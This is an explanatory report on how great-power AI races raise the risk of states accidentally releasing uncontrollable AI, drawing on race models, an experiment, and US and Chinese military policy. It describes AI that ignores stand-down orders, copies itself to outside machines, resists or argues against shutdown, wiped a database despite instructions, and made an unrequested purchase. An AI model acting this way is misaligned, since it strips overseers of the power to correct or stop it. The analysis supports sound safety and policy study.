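# The risk that a state accidentally releases an AI it cannot control while competing with rivals

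## What counts as a state releasing an AI it cannot control?

Governments competing over advanced artificial intelligence may deploy a system, or let one escape, before anyone knows whether people can control it. No official intends the harm, but rivalry adds to the risk by leaving less time to find out what the system will do. Researchers mostly discuss this as part of the wider problem of loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count loss of control as the third danger of a race between the United States and China. The other two, falling behind a rival and setting off a war, are familiar from older arms races.

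In a hypothetical case, a country's cyber-defence agency has built an AI agent, a system that uses software tools and networks to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, to hunt for intruders on government computers. The agency plans six more months of tests, but intelligence analysts report, perhaps wrongly, that a rival will field a similar agent within weeks, and the director deploys the agent immediately. It works well for some days. Then it begins to treat its operators' orders to stand down as signs of an intrusion, copies itself to machines outside the government's network and keeps running there. The agency cannot recall it, and some of those machines are in the rival's country.

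An accidental release happens when an AI system acts, spreads or is held by others outside its owner's control, although no one in charge intended it. If an agency's director ordered an AI agent to wreck foreign hospitals and it obeyed, that would be deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, also separates malicious use from loss of control, which it classes as a malfunction. Most malfunctions are not releases either. If an agent attacked the hospitals because of a fault but stopped when the agency ordered it to stand down, it would not count as a release, however much damage the agent had already done.

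The definition also excludes wars that states start on purpose, though a runaway agent on a rival's machines could look like an attack and start a war. A deliberate cyberattack may also become an accidental release if the attacking agent spreads well past its target and ignores the command to stop.

In this report, a release is "accidental" if the people in charge did not mean to release an AI they could not control, whether or not the AI was working against them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the word differently. It calls loss of control "accidental" when it comes from systemic causes, such as overdependence on AI or many systems interacting too fast for people to step in, and "adversarial" when it comes from an AI that works to undermine human control. If a ministry deployed an adversarial AI that it thought was obedient, the release would still be accidental in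 this report's sense.

### The forms a release can take

Fielding a system too early is the most obvious form of release, and it need not involve the AI escaping. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scenario in which a defence ministry hires a vendor to run military logistics with AI. Economic and geopolitical pressure cuts short the adversarial testing. Over six months the system reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessments, until nobody can override it without disrupting operations. The ministry discovers only in combat that forward positions are short of supplies. It loses control even though the software never leaves its computers, because switching the system off would be too disruptive.

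A release can also happen without a launch. Control can fail during internal deployment, when a developer or agency uses a model in its own work before, or without, making it available to others. A system still in training or testing may also reach computers that its operators do not control.

Finally, outsiders may steal a model's weights, or insiders may leak them. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing nodes, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists the consequences: nobody can recall the model, users can strip its safeguards more easily, and they can run it where no one is watching. The same should be true of a stolen copy. The thief acts on purpose, but for the owner the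 loss is an accident, and the thief may understand the system even less than the owner did.

### Who counts as the state

Militaries, intelligence agencies and state laboratories count. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives a worked example from intelligence work, in which an agency replaces a human officer with an AI agent that reads chat conversations and flags bomb plots. The agent has access to the internet, news feeds and national intelligence data, and human controllers check samples of what it flags and what it lets pass.

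Private firms count when they build AI under state contract or pressure. Leaving them out would miss much of the problem, because companies build the most capable AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the work also needs scarce specialists. A government in a hurry will therefore usually buy from a firm, or press one to deliver sooner, and the firm's engineers will then decide how much testing fits the deadline. A June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) makes collaboration with the private sector official US policy on AI, and one of its aims is to cultivate "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities".

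A company that rushes out a chatbot counts as a state actor for this purpose when a government's contract or demand caused the rush, but not when the company was only trying to beat another company. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which was the reason.

### Why a system might not obey

The usual worry is misalignment, in which an AI pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this arises. First, developers may specify the objective badly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, a system earns rewards for wanted behaviour, but the reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal, which is harder to see because training rewards behaviour and reveals little about the reasons for it. Many different goals can produce the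 same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new conditions. For a military system, those conditions might be its first real crisis.

A state can lose control of an AI that is not malicious, conscious or even misaligned, because a software fault can also leave people unable to stop it. Before deploying any system, a government needs to know its controllability, meaning how reliably people can direct, correct and shut it down in the conditions where they will use it.

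Artificial general intelligence would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An accidental release requires neither, since the cyber agent in the opening case only has to be good at its job and hard to find. But superintelligence would affect whether people could ever recover. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a system would have strong reasons to prevent a shutdown, and could spread copies of itself or persuade people not to shut it down.

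Recent official usage in the United States has made the term "super intelligence" less clear. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses the phrase to refer broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. An executive order extended the new name across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A US official who speaks of controlling "super intelligence" may now mean any kind of AI.

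### Degrees of loss of control

There is no agreed definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". On evidence from before December 2025, its experts judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a looser test, which is whether operators can reliably predict, constrain or override what a system pursues. Under that test, the July 2026 security incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI model evaluation, already counts. Chinese writers have no established definition of loss of control for AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The glossary says the Chinese word can mean either that a thing fails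 to run by its rules or by human wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. If Washington and Beijing ever discuss an accident of this kind, they may therefore first have to establish that they mean the same event.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), replaces the single definition with degrees of loss of control, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more and stopping what it has already set going. If an AI had helped to start an epidemic, for example, switching it off would not stop the disease from spreading. The researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate in dollars. They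 scored each cost as 100 × log(cost) ÷ log(550 trillion), so that a loss of $550 trillion scores 100.

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The ceiling is $1.4 billion, a score of about 62. The figure comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event at $1 billion; the rest is inflation. One real example is a coding AI that wiped a company's live database after users had told it to change nothing. Another is an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
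- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People do eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible. The remaining four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

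Stix and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, and treat deviations as possible early warnings. They argue that no concrete scenario in the literature falls below the $1.4 billion line. This may be weak support for their definition, since the least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to $30 billion and they chose works about the implications of future AI, which tend to describe disasters.

 

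A bigger weakness is that the chart uses the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so the two cannot vary independently. In the opening case, copies of a cyber agent that sit on foreign machines for years, doing little damage and resisting every attempt at removal, would score low on severity and very high on persistence, but the chart has no place for them. Dollars are also a poor measure for a state, because an agent that does almost no damage could still do it on a nuclear-armed rival's networks during a crisis.

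Still, the degrees are useful, and the researchers call the boundaries between them approximate. They add that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. They also note that a strict loss of control could begin in one country and spread to all the others, which gives every government a selfish reason to care how carefully its rivals work.

### Danzig's "Technology Roulette"

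Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, had earlier made a version of this case to the American military in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepts the United States' reasons for pursuing technological superiority but denies that superiority amounts to security. He argues that complex, opaque and novel technologies that interact with one another will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and openings for sabotage. He therefore expects the American national security establishment to lose control of its creations more than once.

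Danzig argues that deterrence, the standard defence of superiority, works on people who are deciding whether to attack. It "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", because an accident involves no decision that a threat could change.

Superiority also does not last, because other countries copy or steal new technology soon after it appears. Danzig thinks their safety standards are likely to be lower and their safety budgets smaller. Each American advance thus spreads to less careful users, and the number of systems that can interact in unexpected ways grows. Danzig expects progress towards superiority to raise the risk of losing control, but concedes that nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

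The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", a person with the final say. American policy rests on it. War Room, the US Army War College's journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop." Danzig finds the benefit small and declining. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with him, gives the clearest explanation. Commanders see a modern battle through screens, so they have to check the machine using information that the machine itself supplies. If an AI blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, a human still decides whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country. Speed and complexity make human control even harder. In 1914, for example, the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia alone, and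 the generals answered that changing the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos.

Later research mostly supports Danzig here. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how people over-rely on automated systems even when other information contradicts them, and how this erodes their ability to control an AI. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. It also cites a clinical study that is relevant to the "declining" part of the claim. Three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. These were civilian tasks, and soldiers with other training and more at stake may do better, though time pressure is unlikely to help.

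The step about other countries' standards is weaker. Danzig says only that it is likely, and he is an American judging other countries. The leading country may just as well be the one that cuts corners. The argument shows that winning a race doesn't remove the risk of accidents, but it doesn't show whether falling behind would be safer. Danzig recommends planning for accidents, designing systems that fail gracefully, and helping opponents keep control of their systems.

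Danzig wrote before today's models existed. The AI failures in the 2018 coverage come from image-recognition software that confused a baseball bat with a toothbrush, and Danzig regarded a military AI that turns hostile as an extreme case, much less likely than simple error. Agents that write code and work for hours unsupervised strengthen Danzig's points about opacity and human oversight. Danzig addressed those points to armed forces, but companies now build the most capable systems, so they need to heed them too.

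## How does rivalry push a government to accept less safety?

A government that loses control of an AI endangers its own people, so it has good reason to test the system properly first. But testing takes time, and a rival might finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this conflict mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

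### The race model

Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities because their AIs never run.

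In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. So e is also the winner's advantage, which is how much better off a team is if it gets the advanced AI first instead of its rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) adapted the model to states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and they note that e can be high because two countries are old enemies or because the technology would bring a large gain in power. When the gain is small, as with a slightly better fighter jet, even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on safety.

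Now take two states that know each other's capability, and call the difference the lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can still win, but only if its own safety is below s − lead. Winning that way is worth almost s − lead to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The laggard therefore overtakes if

s − lead > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead ÷ e.

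The leader chooses the most safety it can have without provoking this, which is s = lead ÷ e, or complete safety if the lead is bigger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and the enmity e at 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles its safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

| Lead | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
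| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A close race is dangerous because each safety precaution the leader takes reduces its lead. When the lead is tiny, the leader has room for almost no precautions, since the rival could win by cutting its own safety very slightly. In a dead heat, both sides take no precautions (s = 0) and disaster is certain, even if they dislike each other only slightly. Neither can improve matters by being careful alone, because the other would then win with no precautions at all. Game theorists call a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone a Nash equilibrium.

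The laggard never wins in this version of the model, but its willingness to cut corners makes the leader cut them too. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the laggard. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the values would rise to 1 and 0.5. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to be careful, if it held. But if the leader kept to full safety, the laggard could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7, which would be worth more to the laggard than the 0.5 it would get by keeping its word.

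Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and the importance of skill. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ = 1, e = 1 and the teams know each other's capability, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Raising µ to 2 makes large leads more common and lowers the two-team figure to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI in which skipping precautions saves little time.

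### What each side knows about the other

One might expect better intelligence about a rival to make a race safer, since a government that overestimates its rival may rush for nothing. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

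| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is unrealistic, but it is always the safest, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. Which of the last two columns is safer depends on the case. A state that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, and a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. States that know everyone's capability take big risks when they are close, which can happen between two strong states as easily as between two weak ones.

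In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, because research is uncertain and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Their number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is still ahead by 0.3 after its precautions have reduced its performance wins 57% of the time at m = 1 and 95% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the results become those of the original model.

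More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9), knowing the rival's capability made the race safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At low decisiveness, luck matters a great deal, so a state that learns it is level with its rival still gains little by cutting safety, and one that learns it is far behind may stop trying. Luck hardly matters at high decisiveness, and states that learn they are level compete by cutting safety.

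Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how sure governments are about the pace of research, using the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments understood much better what the work required. Secrecy tightened, and American spending on the project reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944. By the same logic, a government that is convinced AI progress will be fast and predictable will act as if the race is decisive, whether or not it is. For this reason, the researchers warned against giving in to hype. They wrote when surveyed experts still expected human-level AI to be decades away, and their warning is weaker if governments' confidence turns out to be justified.

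In their missile example, secrecy was harmful. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its intercontinental missiles without proving that it had them, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built its own missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Openness had a similar effect when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower responded by giving new priority to a delayed American project. These cases fit the theory, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and they mostly show that governments sped up, with much less evidence of how much safety anyone gave up.

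Two of their extensions matter for accidental releases. In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a state can lose the race and still let an AI escape during testing or internal deployment. When the researchers made the risk depend on both sides' precautions, the race became more dangerous, because each state controls only part of the total risk and its own care does less to protect it. In the second extension, governments differ in how much a disaster would hurt them. A government that minds less takes more risk, and its more careful rival responds by cutting its own safety. The researchers expect democracies to mind more than autocracies. That is debatable for AI, but any government that expects to escape the worst of an accident can have this effect on a more careful rival, whatever its political system.

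### The frustrated laggard

In the original model, a bigger lead never reduces safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found exceptions in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) by modeling the race over multiple periods. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Knowledge grows randomly over time, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

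A laggard waits if it is so far behind that its technology would hardly work, or if it doesn't mind losing very much. The race is then fairly safe, and becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. But a laggard that dreads losing, and whose technology might just be good enough, will deploy it at once even though it barely understands it, because waiting would probably mean defeat. If this laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so a closer race would be safer. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader may also hurry, to end the race before the laggard causes an accident.

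The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a laggard gambles. In the Armstrong model, a leader that knows the laggard's capability cuts its own safety just enough to make the gamble not worthwhile. In the later model, the gamble can succeed, so a desperate state takes it. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a second-best system, fielded early, could still bring a real advantage. In cyber operations it plausibly could, since an attacker needs only one way in.

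In both models, more enmity never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues think outside countries may do better to reduce enmity than to try to adjust the gap between the rivals.

### What people did in a race experiment

All of this assumes that decision-makers calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave by recruiting participants online and pairing them to play companies in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them South African. The game is derived from the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful development costs more and is slower.

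In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

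Before collecting data, the researchers registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. But after the first round, people in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 64% in a 10% group that the researchers added later. In the 90% group, someone who played Unsafe 56% of the time and won had about an even chance of losing everything. A separate test of the participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

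The payoffs in the 90% group help explain this. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. A player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would get about 5. The pair therefore did far better if both chose Safe, but a player who didn't trust the other to do so had a reason to choose Unsafe.

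The opponent's last move did predict people's choices. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so rose by more than 80% in the fullest analysis. The effect of being behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimate is reversed, with being ahead associated with more Unsafe play.

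Fernández Domingos and Han say that they found these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and that the patterns don't establish cause. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It still gives some support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to the other, but only weak support to the idea of frustrated laggards. Officials with a country's security at stake may also behave differently from people playing for £2.

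### What language models did in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study is more a follow-up than an independent check. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rate was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which came closest to people.

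Players with similar averages could still play differently. Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people barely adjusted to the risk. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was position in the race, though the model chose Unsafe too rarely for the prediction to work well. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. This looks like fear of falling behind, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk. Changing that description from the most cautious version to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

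It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17%. The results of war games in which language models stand in for governments may therefore reflect the choice of model and the wording of the prompt more than how states behave. An official who asks a model whether to speed up has much the same problem, because the answer may also depend on the model and the wording.

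### Where the models could mislead

The race models treat each state as one decision-maker. In practice, a ministry may fear the foreign rival while the contractor that decides how much testing to do fears losing the contract to another firm at home. If each firm counts as a separate team, the race has more entrants and is usually more dangerous. Organisations also keep rushing after the reason for haste has gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of nuclear planning, mention that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A unified, rational government would have restored its precautions then.

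Another simplification is that the Armstrong model is static, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, so the teams choose once and never react to each other. The experiment suggests that this omission matters, since people responded above all to what their opponent had just done. Reactions could make a race worse if one state's shortcut prompts another's, or better if restraint spreads.

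The models assume that everyone knows what winning is worth, but no government knows what it would gain from advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that states may overestimate the gain. If they do, e is lower than governments think, and they are giving up too much safety for what they would gain. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but in the derivation above the laggard's enmity, not the leader's, limits the leader's safety. A leading state could therefore take more precautions if it made its victory less frightening to the other side, for example by credibly promising to share the benefits.

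In the Armstrong model, e measures how bad losing is compared with the disaster, so a government that comes to see the disaster as worse has a lower e and takes more care. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a grimmer conclusion. If the winner's advantage is large enough, the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable, and players deploy early however big the shared catastrophe would be. Both results assume that officials believe the catastrophe could happen, and many may not.

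*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the original model also assumes a disaster hurts everyone equally, whereas an escaped AI might do most of its damage in the state that released it. This assumption seems to matter less. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which only the deploying state suffers, and their main results held because the fear of losing was enough to make states take risks.

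The assumption that safety always slows a team down matters more. In a LessWrong discussion, a reader of the original paper suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. An agent that ignores instructions is less useful as well as dangerous. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the team that is behind would gain half as much speed from each cut in safety. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%, the same improvement as halving the enmity. If all safety work made the AI more capable, cutting it would only slow a team down, so both sides would choose complete safety however much they hated each other.

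A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose that safety work up to s = 0.5 doesn't slow development, or even improves the AI, and that work beyond that point slows it as before. Neither side gains by going below 0.5, so when the two are level, both stop there and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 100%. Competing sides would then do the safety work that customers and commanders notice, such as making the AI follow instructions on everyday tasks, and skip the rest. The skipped work probably includes much of what determines whether the AI can be controlled, such as tests for goals that become apparent only in new conditions, and emergency shutdown procedures.

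Safety work can also backfire by making governments willing to deploy more powerful AI. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity (0.3), both states avoid their most powerful version as long as each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If research lowers that chance below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage of the race, and the overall risk rises. It falls again only with further safety improvements. This matters less at high enmity, because states may already be using their most dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can cut the risk substantially. This would be hard to do, since nobody knows in advance where the threshold lies.

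## Are the United States and China trading safety for speed?

The race models predict that closely matched rivals will both cut their precautions. The evidence on whether the United States and China are doing so comes from what each government has written, bought and ordered. American leaders have told their armed forces in writing to accept more risk in order to move faster. The Chinese military is experimenting with many of the same tools, but no comparable Chinese order has come to light, though China publishes much less about its military plans.

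### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo setting out AI policy for the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy has since made the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

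How much this sentence reveals depends on what Hegseth means by "alignment", which he doesn't define. The sentence comes in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times, so he may have meant agreement between offices rather than whether an AI pursues the goals its users intended. The Decoder and CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, both read it in the second sense. They are probably right, but the sentence alone is weak evidence.

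The orders in the rest of the memo are better evidence, because they change procedures. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a "primary procurement criterion". A company that wanted three months of military testing for each new model would be at a disadvantage. Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. That could include MIL-STD-882, one of the military's main safety standards, which defines how much risk is acceptable in a system.

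Officials must also report monthly on how fast the leading projects deploy AI. One of these projects, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department now measures success by adoption rate instead of reliability. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth asks for measures of "mission impact" as well as usage, and a tool that often fails should score badly on impact. But a system could score very well on impact for a year and then ignore an order to stop.

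Hegseth does not order anyone to skip a test. Legal requirements stay in force, and one project is to develop a "rapid and secure" method for deploying agents. CNAS calls the urgency appropriate, given China's interest in the same technology, but it expects growing pressure to loosen safeguards as models improve. Military users currently limit what an AI can do, for example by running cyber tools in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and by withholding the authority to carry out plans. These limits sacrifice more usefulness as models become more capable, because a very capable cyber agent is most useful with direct access to the internet. A department that rewards speed will find the pressure to loosen them hard to resist.

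### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memo also challenges the limits that AI companies place on their products. It calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. In early 2026 the department and Anthropic clashed openly. CNAS attributes the dispute partly to differing views on how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military work.

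The department has a reasonable case. Elected governments decide what their armed forces may do, and a commander can't have a supplier's terms of service blocking a lawful operation halfway through. But the law mostly covers what soldiers may do with a weapon, not whether a particular model is dependable enough for the job. The developer often knows most about that, because it has watched the model fail in training and testing. If the contract permits every lawful use, a developer that distrusts its model in some role can warn the military but can't rule the role out. Otherwise it can only refuse the contract, and the work then goes to a supplier with fewer doubts or a better model. CNAS adds that such disagreements can slow adoption, so the department may lose some of the speed it was trying to gain.

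### Washington beyond the Pentagon

The most explicit American call for a race came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. Rendall and colleagues recount that it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Under the January strategy, Hegseth instead wants to buy whatever private companies have just released to the public, rather than rely on a secret state laboratory like the Manhattan Project.

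American policy has nevertheless moved away from caution. The Trump administration has promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Rendall and colleagues also point to the drive to dismiss probationary federal employees in early 2025, which covered most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. Technology companies have encouraged this shift. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, with the message "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the same argument against AI safety regulation. Both men had money at stake, so their claims about China are weak evidence, though they may be right.

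In December 2025, however, the US administration allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. A government that believed it was in a race for world dominance would be unlikely to sell its rival such chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing. Its looser attitude to both safety and exports may come from a general dislike of restrictions on American business.

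Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that rivalry need not force a country to lower its safety standards. They note that American engineers developed formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, similar to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and West want comparable limits for military AI, and think that fielding weaker systems would hurt the United States more than it would hurt China. The history supports their argument, but the method is harder to apply to AI. Nobody can yet calculate how often a model will pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, the way engineers can estimate how often a valve fails.

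### What the Chinese military is buying

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) hasn't published official guidance on how it would fight with AI, so researchers study its procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Most have fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, but some requests are ambitious, including one for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

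Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This may be the study's most worrying detail for keeping control of the software, because the officers who are supposed to notice its mistakes are the ones whose judgement their superiors already doubt.

Language models have since become a large part of the demand. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025 for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives examples. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, and another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.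 A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range connected to DeepSeek and other models and capable of "intelligent attack". *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that the PLA supplier DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous agent OpenClaw, in March 2026.

These documents show what units asked for, but they reveal much less about what the units received or how they use it. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't judge the scale of adoption. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), couldn't verify all the tenders the Jamestown researchers had seen. McFaul and Bresnick were also arguing for tighter chip controls, which gave them a reason to choose striking examples.

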